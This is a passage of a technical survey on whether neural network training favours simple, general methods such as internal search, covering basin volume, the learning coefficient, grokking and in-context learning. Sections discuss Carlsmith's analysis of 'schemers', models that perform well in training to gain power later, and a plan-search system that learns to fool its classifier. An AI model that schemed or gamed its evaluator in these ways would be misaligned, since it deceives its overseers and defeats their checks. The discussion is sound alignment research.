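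Zero eigenvalues also make a basin's volume difficult to define. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss rises by ½λs² after a distance s, so it reaches a threshold T at a distance of √(2T/λ). With T = 0.02, that distance is 0.1 for a curvature of 4 and 1 for a curvature of 0.04. For a curvature of zero it is infinite, and one such direction makes the estimated volume of the whole basin infinite, so two basins that each have one can't be compared by size. The solutions to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² = 0, for example, really do form an infinitely long line.

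Hebbar suggested weighting the volume by the distribution from which training draws its starting point, or adding a penalty on large weights. Scherlis and Belrose use the first method. Their number of bits rises as a language model trains, as expected of a measure of complexity. With a penalty, the volume depends on the penalty's strength. In the example above, a flat direction extends for a distance of 2 if the penalty adds 0.01 to every curvature, and 20 if it adds 0.0001. For a solution with 100 more flat directions than its rival, this change alone would multiply the ratio of its volume to the rival's by 10¹⁰⁰.

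*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* questions the use of the Hessian itself. The Hessian combines derivatives of the loss with derivatives of the network's outputs. The essay argues that the loss derivatives mostly reflect how far the outputs are from the right answers, so they have little to do with generalization, and that the gradients of the outputs matter instead. The dot products of these gradients, gᵢ · gⱼ, measure how much a training step that changes the output on one example also changes it on another. They form the core of the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling how networks generalize. The essay proposes studying them directly.

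A commenter there gave a reason why second derivatives can't be enough. Consider three losses with a single weight and the same solution, w = 0:

| Loss | Curvature at w = 0 | Width of the region where the loss is below 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.000002 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.002 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.02 |

The Hessian is zero at the minimum of both w⁴ and w⁶, although the region is ten times as wide for w⁶. In a network with many such directions, these factors multiply. The commenter thought the intuition behind broad basins was largely right but needed heavy caveats, and recommended the learning coefficient as a better measure.

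### Whether search needs fewer parameters

A better measure of volume would still not prove the last step of Wentworth's argument, that search fixes fewer parameters than the heuristics it would replace. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* has since strengthened the general idea by proving that random parameter settings favour functions that need fewer relevant parameters, but it doesn't establish whether policies that plan are among those functions.

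Whether volume favours search over heuristics probably depends on whether the architecture can reuse weights. If a search step takes one million weights and has to run 20 times, and heuristics for the same task would take 15 million, then search fixes 14 million fewer weights than the heuristics in a recurrent network, which can reuse the same step. A feedforward network needs a separate copy of the step for each run, so search fixes 5 million more weights than the heuristics, and volume would favour the heuristics.

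Nesov defended the volume argument but thought it was misleading to conclude that training selects for "explicit search", because most short programs that produce a given behaviour are not coherent optimizers. In a later, unanswered comment on johnswentworth's essay, Daniel Murfet asked whether any general principle of Bayesian statistics implies that general-purpose search algorithms come to dominate among the models that fit the data.

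## A more exact measure of volume, and the debate since 2023

Murfet's question belongs to singular learning theory, a part of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. In the 2022 calculations, a single direction without curvature made a basin's volume infinite. Watanabe's theory instead measures how fast the volume of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter, and this rate is finite even where the curvature is zero.

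### How fast the volume shrinks

Take a bounded region around a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own. As ε gets close to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and λ is the learning coefficient. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more good settings are left under a strict standard. Watanabe defined the coefficient for a whole model, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. In terms of bits, halving an already small permitted loss takes about λ more bits of precision.

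With a single weight and the loss w², the loss is below ε between −√ε and √ε, an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Two weights with the loss w₁² + w₂² give a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and each direction in which the loss stays constant lowers λ by ½. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², for example, has two weights but a λ of ½. Its solutions form an infinite line, but λ depends only on how the width of the strip around that line shrinks with ε.

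In the examples so far, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. This rule fails for the loss w⁴, which is below ε on an interval of width 2ε^¼, so λ is ¼. Any change to the weight from zero still raises the loss, but the weight adds only half as much to λ as it does when the loss is w².

The loss (w₁w₂)² is zero if either weight is zero, so the good settings form a cross whose arms widen towards the centre. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). Here λ is ½, and the logarithm appears because m is 2. The table also includes w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues.

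| Loss | Number of weights | λ | Shrinkage of the volume when ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| w² | 1 | ½ | 100-fold |
| (w₁w₂)² | 2 | ½, with a logarithm | about 55-fold |
| w⁴ | 1 | ¼ | 10-fold |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | ¼ | about 10-fold |

Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables leaves λ the same. For example, substituting w = 10u turns the loss w² into 100u². The curvature is then a hundred times as large and the good interval a tenth as wide, but λ is still ½. Curvature and width were poor measures of complexity because they depend on how the model is written down.

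### Fit against simplicity

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and shifts it towards settings that predict the data well. The probability that a region ends up with depends on its free energy F, and lower is better:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss of the solution in that region. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second grows much more slowly, so the preferred solution can change as more data are added.

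Suppose a crude rule has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a more detailed solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,921, so the learner strongly favours the crude rule. With a million examples, they are about 110,138 and 101,382, so the learner favours the detailed solution. The preference switches at roughly 104,000 examples. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compare this to a high upfront cost that a better fit repays a little with every example.

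This gives Wentworth's 2022 argument a precise form. If a search routine and a bundle of heuristics fit the data equally well, learning favours the one with the lower λ, by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. Wentworth's argument would need search either to have the lower λ or to fit the data slightly better. With a slightly better fit, enough data would favour search even if its λ were higher.

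The formula leaves out the constant c, which can matter a lot for realistic amounts of data. For example, a weight in a search routine that runs on every input might have a loss of w², while a weight in a heuristic that applies to one input in a million has a loss of 10⁻⁶w². Both have a λ of ½. But if the permitted loss is 10⁻⁸, the first weight has to stay within an interval of width 0.0002 and the second within one of width 0.2. A large store of rarely used heuristics may therefore reduce the volume much less than its coefficient suggests.

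Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, either. Urdshals and colleagues cite experiments on a toy network in which the loss fell as the coefficient rose, both when a Bayesian learner got more data and when gradient descent took more steps. So far, theory explains only the Bayesian result.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting at the trained parameters and wandering around nearby with a noisy version of gradient descent, while a penalty on distance keeps the parameters from drifting away. They then take

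(n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

Disturbing the parameters of a simple solution changes the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answer in the one-weight examples. If the walk visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−aw²), where a is n / log n, the average of w² is 1/(2a), and multiplying by a gives ½. The same calculation for w⁴ gives ¼.

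Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, because theorists have worked out their true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. When the researchers then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had already reached zero. A stronger penalty on large weights also went with a lower coefficient. This suggests that small weights and large volume tend to go together, which is relevant to the argument between Vendrov and Bushnaq about weight decay, but it has no bearing on program length.

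Urdshals and colleagues ran a different kind of check on language models. They took Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters at various stages of training, rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. A model that needs more values is less compressible. The number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), although they left some checkpoints out of the fits. Both quantities also rise during training, so some correlation between them was likely anyway. When they compressed the models by replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the relationship was looser, and for the largest model it levelled off late in training.

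The estimates themselves have serious problems, most of which Urdshals and colleagues list:

- They come out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. If the loss of the largest model curved upwards in every direction, its coefficient would be 3.45 billion. The truth should be lower than that, but Urdshals and colleagues consider values in the hundreds unrealistic.
- They depend on a temperature setting that should cancel out in theory. The only value with a theoretical justification made the estimates unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues used another.
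- The random walk has no guarantee of converging, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) also points out. That paper gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables.
- A badly chosen step size can let the walk fall into a different solution with a lower loss, which happened in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Smaller steps help but take longer.

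For these reasons, researchers mostly compare estimates within one model or between closely related ones. The theory of Urdshals and colleagues also doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is a large gap if models learn to plan in those stages.

### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose wanted to measure the volume itself at a realistic tolerance, not just the rate at which it shrinks. Their method starts at the trained parameters, moves in a random direction, and measures the distance r it can go before the network's outputs change by more than a set amount. For a network with N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

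The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. One of their networks, an image classifier, has 3.4 million parameters, so a direction that is 1 per cent longer contributes about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as much. Random sampling almost never picks the longest directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flatter directions more often, using statistics that the common training algorithm Adam already keeps, and corrected for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimates a lot, but they don't know how far the estimates still fall below the true value.

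They also trained a "poisoned" copy of the image classifier, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. It fitted its training data but did worse on new images. At first the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra term slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps its volume fell below that of the normal network. One would expect this if networks that generalize badly are more complex, where smaller volume means greater complexity.

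The two approaches give very different exponents for how the volume shrinks. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose found an exponent of about 15 million, half the number of parameters, which is what curvature in every direction would give. Urdshals and colleagues estimated coefficients in the hundreds for the Pythia models. The two groups measured different things, since Scherlis and Belrose required the outputs to stay the same, which is stricter than requiring a low loss, and used a starting distribution that cuts off very long flat directions. Even so, the gap is so large that the absolute numbers deserve little weight.

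The local coefficient has one advantage over the random-sampling experiments in the dispute about search. It is defined at a particular parameter setting, so it could differ between a network that searches and one that follows the same policy without searching. None of these papers compares the two.

### Why a low coefficient need not mean a short program

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length through a two-part code, which first describes a model and then uses it to describe the data. The model only has to be precise enough that its errors are around 1/n, since n examples can't justify a finer distinction. Models that fill more volume get shorter descriptions, and describing the right one then takes about λ log₂ n bits. With a million examples and a λ of 100, that is about 2,000 bits.

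The architecture again fixes this code, so a short name need not mean a short program. Murfet, who worked on both coefficient papers, has shown how the two lengths can differ. He considers a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads its program from a tape, and lets it misread each symbol of the program with some small probability. These error probabilities are the parameters. If misreading a symbol never changes the output, the symbol adds nothing to the coefficient. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the symbol adds up to ½. But if the output stays correct after up to s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2).

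For example, a machine could run its program three times and output the majority answer. If it misreads a symbol with probability p on each run, the majority is wrong only when at least two runs misread it, which happens with a probability of about 3p². The squared error is then about 9p⁴ instead of p², so the symbol adds ¼ to the coefficient instead of ½. Suppose the original program has 100 symbols, and the instructions for repeating and voting add 20 more, which aren't protected in this way. The original program has a coefficient of 50, while the new one has a coefficient of 25 + 10 = 35, even though it is longer and takes about three times as long to run.

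So tolerance of errors counts as a kind of simplicity here, and a program can gain it by running longer. This complicates both the 2019 argument, which equated simple with short, and the 2022 objection, which treated repeated computation mainly as a disadvantage. A search might tolerate errors well, because a mistake about one candidate often leaves another that is nearly as good, or badly, because it uses the same faulty step on every candidate. Murfet speculates that an agent with effective control over its environment could correct its errors as it acts and so use a simpler policy, which might connect simplicity to goal-directed behaviour. Nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction.

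A 2026 online discussion of deep learning as a form of program synthesis reached a similar view from another direction. The essayist who started it distinguished a network's parameters, the "effective program" they implement, and the function that program computes. Gradient descent can only adjust the program the network currently contains and has no access to the shortest program for the function, and two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. The essayist thought the Bayesian account might be about 80 per cent of the explanation. One difference is that a Bayesian learner gives pseudorandom functions some probability, whereas gradient descent practically never finds them.

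### How much a simpler goal could save

Meanwhile, safety researchers had been using simplicity to argue about which goals a trained optimizer would have. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether training would produce "schemers", models that perform well in training to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could select a very simple one.

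Carlsmith found most discussions of simplicity too vague and separated two meanings. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to implement the algorithm. He preferred the second because training has a limited number of parameters to allocate, and if an algorithm needs fewer of them, the rest can improve performance in other ways. He also warned against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, because that makes it trivially true that simple hypotheses are more likely.

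He then estimated the saving for a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most a million parameters. A goal that does without one therefore saves at most a millionth of the model. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so a simpler goal can only save parameters used to point to a concept as the goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

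Saving 50 parameters is negligible if what matters is how much the freed parameters can improve performance, which is the version of the argument Carlsmith found most convincing. The saving matters much more in terms of volume. If each parameter adds ½ to the coefficient, the two coefficients differ by 25, and with a million examples a Bayesian learner would favour the simpler goal by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, as long as both models fit equally well. A difference in loss of about 0.0003 per example would cancel this advantage. Carlsmith guessed that schemers would do slightly worse in training because scheming requires extra reasoning, and that this would substantially outweigh any gain in simplicity. His comparison assumes that the model already pursues goals, so it doesn't help decide whether training produces an optimizer.

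### Counting functions or counting parameters

Carlsmith also discussed a counting argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer because more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. There are more ways for a network to memorize its training data than to generalize from it, because a network that only memorizes can do anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes has to behave in a specific way. By the same reasoning, networks should nearly always fail on new inputs.

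Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible input–output tables has about 430 million digits. Only about one in 10⁴²⁶⁷ of these tables fits the training examples, but the number that do still has about 430 million digits, and almost none of them get even half of the other sums right. The trained network generalized anyway, even though networks can represent the bad solutions. Researchers have deliberately trained poisoned networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on new data.

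Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities, and they saw no justification for dividing them by goal. They also doubted that networks have a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with one goal or another, since machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information that the current goal doesn't need.

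They argued that even a real internal search might not pursue its objective in any dangerous way. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This is search in the narrow sense. With more candidates, the system would start to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room without ever operating. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrators, because nothing in the classifier's training would make the classifier give such a plan an extreme score.

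Hubinger replied that the parody goes wrong by counting functions instead of ways of implementing them. A simple function has a huge number of implementations because most of the available space is free to hold anything. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of space. If a general rule needs 50 of them, the other 950 can be filled in 2⁹⁵⁰ ways. If memorizing the training data needs 300, only 2⁷⁰⁰ programs do so, even counting every possible behaviour on new inputs. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said the counting arguments he likes had always been about parameter settings.

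This brought the two sides closer than the essay's title suggests. Another participant pointed out that a draft of the essay had given the same diagnosis. A critic still objected to Hubinger's claim, made in a talk, that there was only one "saint", a model that simply pursues the goal it was trained on. The critic thought this made no sense if one counts parameter settings, since many settings produce identical behaviour, and added that nobody knows enough about parameter settings to count them. Hubinger answered that the talk had been a high-level explanation, and that he usually reasons about training using a stand-in he can analyse, such as a preference for small circuits or fast programs. That answers the parody, but the conclusion then depends on how well the stand-in resembles training.

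Wentworth agreed that the essay had refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument. He thought a better version, essentially his own 2022 argument, relies on compression or singular learning theory. One of the essay's authors called this argument confused and asked for a rigorous definition of search and a reason why search would be compressive in the sense that matters for neural networks.

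In his answer, Wentworth conceded that he didn't think anyone understood search or the biases of networks well enough to give a rigorous definition or a formal compression argument, though he pointed out that every science goes through such a stage. He was also fairly sceptical, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures, which was one reason he expected most of the extreme risk to come from importantly different ones. He thought current models had some general-purpose search outside the network, when they imitate people thinking out loud, but that it didn't yet work very well.

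Another commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that compression favours general search over a vast number of special-case heuristics, but asked why a wide range of goals would then be about equally likely. The same preference for simplicity should concentrate probability on the simplest goal that fits the training data. A further commenter asked whether singular learning theory supports general-purpose search at all.

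## When training prefers a general method to memorised answers

Part of the compression argument doesn't depend on what counts as search. If a network can solve a task either with a compact general method or by storing a long list of answers, training should arrive at the general method once the list is long enough. Researchers can test this in small networks, where they can work out both solutions and measure which one a network uses.

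### Learning to add on a clock

The best-known case is grokking, in which a network first fits its training data but fails on new examples, then starts to get the new examples right much later in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830 pairs, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). It had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but it did badly on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

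By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method behind the late improvement. The network turns each number into an angle, so that a becomes 2πka/113 for a few whole numbers k. It then combines the angles of the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over several values of k. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest. With only one value of k, some wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. This network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

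These five frequencies made it possible to follow the general method during training. Deleting them from the output of a half-trained network shows how much the network relies on the method, and deleting everything else shows how well the method works alone. The network hardly used the frequencies while it was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the general method gradually took over on the training pairs, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. The network then lost its memorised answers, and it started to do well on new pairs only at this point. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which masks the general one until the memorised solution is weak enough.

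This is relevant to the 2019 worry that training can't reach a search routine because a partly formed one brings no gain. The trigonometric method also took thousands of epochs to form without any visible improvement on new pairs. But the sum of the squared weights fell during those epochs, so the unfinished method did bring some gain. The method may be easier to reach because it can be built in pieces, with each added frequency making the right answer stand out a little more. It isn't clear that a half-built search routine would bring a similar gain.

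### Which penalty the general method needs

The general method appeared only when something penalised or disrupted the memorised one. Without weight decay, the network kept its memorised answers and didn't seem to form the trigonometric method. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. At two of the three dropout rates Nanda and colleagues tried, all three runs grokked. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty) never led to grokking.

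That last result is a problem for the view that simplicity means using few parameters, because an L1 penalty tends to push weights all the way to zero. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the trigonometric method needs to spread its computation over many neurons, which weight decay and dropout encourage and an L1 penalty discourages. The result fits Ivan Vendrov's reply to johnswentworth that weight decay selects for small weights rather than short programs.

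The amount of data also affected when the network generalized. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, it did not generalize within 40,000 epochs, and with 60 per cent or more it generalized immediately. When a network learned to add five-digit numbers, grokking occurred if it trained repeatedly on the same 700 examples. When every training step used fresh examples, individual sums almost never came up again, so memorising them was no use, and the network improved on training and test data together.

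Even a task as small as modular addition has more than one compact solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues in which transformers learned it by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza". A preference for general methods therefore doesn't by itself determine which one a network will learn.

### The price of each memorised example

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this picture into a theory with testable predictions. They define a circuit as a mechanism inside the network that maps inputs to logits, which are scores for the possible answers that the network converts into probabilities. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

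Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits both give the right answers, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakening the other. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the network learns the memorising circuit first.

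The general circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are, while the memorising circuit grows with each new example. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, the general circuit adds 30 to the weight penalty and memorising adds 0.02 per example (the numbers are invented). Memorising then adds the smaller penalty below 1,500 examples, and the general circuit does above that. Doubling the strength of weight decay would double both penalties, so they would still be equal at 1,500 examples. The reasoning is the same as in the 2019 maze argument, but uses weight norm instead of bits.

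Varma and colleagues used modular addition to test separately how large the weights must be for memorising and for the general method. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew. In networks that used the trigonometric method, the weights needed did not depend on the size of the dataset. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed smaller weights than some of the general ones.

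The theory also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that has already learned the general method should lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking" and found it in modular addition and several other tasks. As they reduced the dataset, final accuracy on new examples dropped sharply from very high to nearly zero, and the drop came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They expected that training near the crossing point might also produce a mixture of the two circuits. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended up with middling accuracy, including one that got 83 per cent of new sums right.

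Ungrokking is probably the most informative of these results for the dispute about search. The network had already learned the general method, so training could reach it, but further training still replaced it with memorised answers. A network that had learned a search routine might lose it in the same way if the situations it trained on became few enough to memorise.

Some results fit the efficiency account less well. In addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at their usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. If the account is right, stronger weight decay should speed up the switch to generalizing without affecting which circuit the network ends up using, so perhaps the weaker runs were just too short. Other researchers have also seen grokking without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and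 suggest that gradient descent itself has some similar effect. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives the efficiency account, and adds that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights.

A more serious limit is that the theory compares only two extremes, memorised answers and a general method. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no intermediate circuits, and they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. Critics of the compression argument have in mind heuristics that fall between the extremes. A rule such as "develop your pieces early" covers far more chess positions than a stored answer but is less general than a search. Showing that training favours a general method over a table of answers doesn't show that it would favour that method over a few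 thousand such rules.

### Recalling old tasks or fitting new ones

A second group of experiments varies the number of tasks instead of the number of examples, which is closer to the 2019 model with N instances. These experiments study in-context learning, where a model infers the task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs, each with an input of eight numbers and a single output. A hidden rule produces each output by multiplying each input number by its own weight, adding up the results, and adding random noise. The rule stays the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of rules in advance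 and used only those in training.

The transformer can handle this in two ways. The first is to recall the training rules, check how well each one fits the pairs so far, and predict with an average that gives the best-fitting rules the most weight. No method has a lower average loss on the training rules. The second is to fit a rule to the pairs directly with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules that were not in its training data.

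Suppose each input is a single number, the only training rules are "output = input" and "output = −input", and the noise variance is 0.25. The model then sees an input of 1 with an output of 0.5. Recall gives the first rule nearly all the weight and estimates a multiplier of 0.96. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25), or 0.4, because it shrinks the estimate towards zero when there is little data. After ten such pairs, recall's estimate is 1.00 and ridge regression's is 0.49. If the true multiplier is 0.5, which was not in training, more examples make recall give even more weight to the wrong rule.

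With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers closely matched recall and did badly on new rules. With more rules, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. To find where training began to favour ridge regression over recall, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformers for longer on the same set of rules. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, longer training made their main model more like recall. Above it, longer training made the model more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

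The 2019 model with N instances predicted the direction of this change, but for a different reason. In that model, training favours search because search performs better. Here, recall always performs better on the training rules, so the transformer loses some accuracy by preferring the general method. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some form of implicit regularization causes this preference. The transformers aren't just recalling the rules with some blurring, because they did better on new rules than a version of recall with the best possible amount of blurring.

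The threshold moved in ways consistent with a pressure against memorising. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also worsened performance. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. This agrees with the 2019 paper's suggestion that limited capacity favours compressed policies, but it also suggests that the pressure weakens as networks grow. Making the main model wider had no effect, so there may be a point beyond which size stops mattering. For rules with 8, 16 and 32 weights, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. It only doubled each time, while the number of possible rules grew exponentially with the number of weights. A network can therefore learn a method that covers all the possible tasks after training on far fewer of them.

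### General methods that fade

In other experiments, transformers learned the general method first and then lost it. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked them to label a ninth. The eight always included the ninth image's character, so a transformer could find the match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so a transformer could instead memorise the labels. To see which method it was using, the researchers tested it on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels, where only copying works.

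Copying appeared early, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Most of these experiments ran for 50 million steps. Earlier ones with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000, before the peak, so they didn't show the decline. Using more characters slowed the decline, but increasing depth didn't.

Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking. Both strategies can get every training example right, so it isn't obvious why training should come to favour stored labels. Their tentative explanation is that a transformer finds the matching image by spreading attention over all the images, and the wrong ones always receive some. Copying therefore stays slightly uncertain, and a stored label can be more exact. With an L2 penalty on the weights, copying seemed to stop declining altogether, which suggests that it needs smaller weights than storing the labels. Varma and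 colleagues suggest that this too is a case of circuit efficiency, but an even stronger penalty brought the decline back.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar reversal in the regression task. With an intermediate number of training rules, their transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later specialized in the training rules. Raventós and colleagues had already seen this in their smaller transformer. Below the threshold, its predictions moved closer to ridge regression and then away from it. Quadrupling the number of rules roughly doubled the time it took to reach the closest point.

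Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence by a tradeoff between loss and complexity that changes during training. Ridge regression is the simpler solution, and recall is more accurate. The free-energy formula nL + λ log n expresses this tradeoff, where L is the loss and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. They tested the explanation by estimating λ, and report that the estimates support it.

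For any finite number of rules, recall has a slightly lower training loss, so on this account the network should eventually switch to recall if it has enough capacity. The apparent diversity threshold could therefore be the point beyond which that switch takes longer than anyone has trained. Raventós and colleagues considered this and trained the smaller transformer four times as long, up to two million steps. The threshold didn't move, and above it the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression. They admit that their runs were finite and used a shrinking learning rate, so a very late switch to recall remains possible.

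### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to cover all these cases with one formula. They used the regression task, a classification task and a game in which the transformer is shown balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In the game, a memorising predictor estimates which of the training urns the balls came from, while a general one counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count. If there are three colours and the first two balls are red, the general predictor gives red a probability of 3/5.

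Wurgaft and colleagues treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weighting changes during training and depends on how well each predictor explains the data and how complex it is. After fitting three free parameters, they could predict the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions they hadn't used for the fit. They did this without looking at the transformers' own weights, so the framework describes the transformers' behaviour well but can't show that they contain two separate mechanisms.

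It also predicts that the time before a transformer switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and their experiments showed such a trend. The free-energy formula gives a rough idea of why. Extra tasks make the memorising solution more complex. They also reduce its advantage in accuracy, because a large enough sample of tasks is hard to distinguish from the full range. Suppose that with 100 tasks the memorising solution has a learning coefficient 100 higher than the general one and a loss 0.1 lower. It then has the lower free energy after about 9,100 examples. If doubling the tasks to 200 doubles the difference in the coefficient to 200 and halves the advantage in loss to 0.05, this takes about 42,600 examples, nearly five times as many.

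This is good evidence for a weaker version of the 2019 claim. Training can favour a general method over memorised answers even when the memorised answers are more accurate, and varied tasks strengthen and prolong that preference. But a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the preference, and in these experiments it sometimes did. Large language models train on far more varied material than any of these networks, which by this account should keep general methods in place for longer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the variety of language, with its many rare words, may be why nobody had documented general methods fading in large models.

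### General methods without search

In an online discussion of simplicity bias, one participant argued that networks must already favour general algorithms over memorised answers, or training wouldn't work, and that this preference would extend to mesa-optimizers. The experiments support the premise, within limits, but the methods they found are hardly search. The trigonometric method scores all 113 answers, as any classifier scores its labels, but only after computing the sum as an angle. Copying a label means finding a match, and none of the tasks requires a plan of several steps.

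Ridge regression is close to Gaussian elimination, which doesn't compare candidates, although a transformer might approximate ridge regression by running a form of gradient descent on the examples in its input. The memorising solution is closer to search in the narrow sense, because its formula scores every stored rule against the evidence and relies most on the best ones. Both formulas describe the network's predictions but don't show how it computes them. If the computation does resemble the formulas, more varied training moved these transformers away from comparing candidates and towards calculating the answer directly.

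## Search and heuristics found inside trained networks

The networks in those experiments learned general methods, but none of their tasks required planning. Other researchers have looked inside networks that play games or find paths, tasks where the right first step depends on later ones. Some of these networks represent future steps and use them to choose the current one, which counts as search under some definitions but not others.

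### Evidence of a plan and evidence of search

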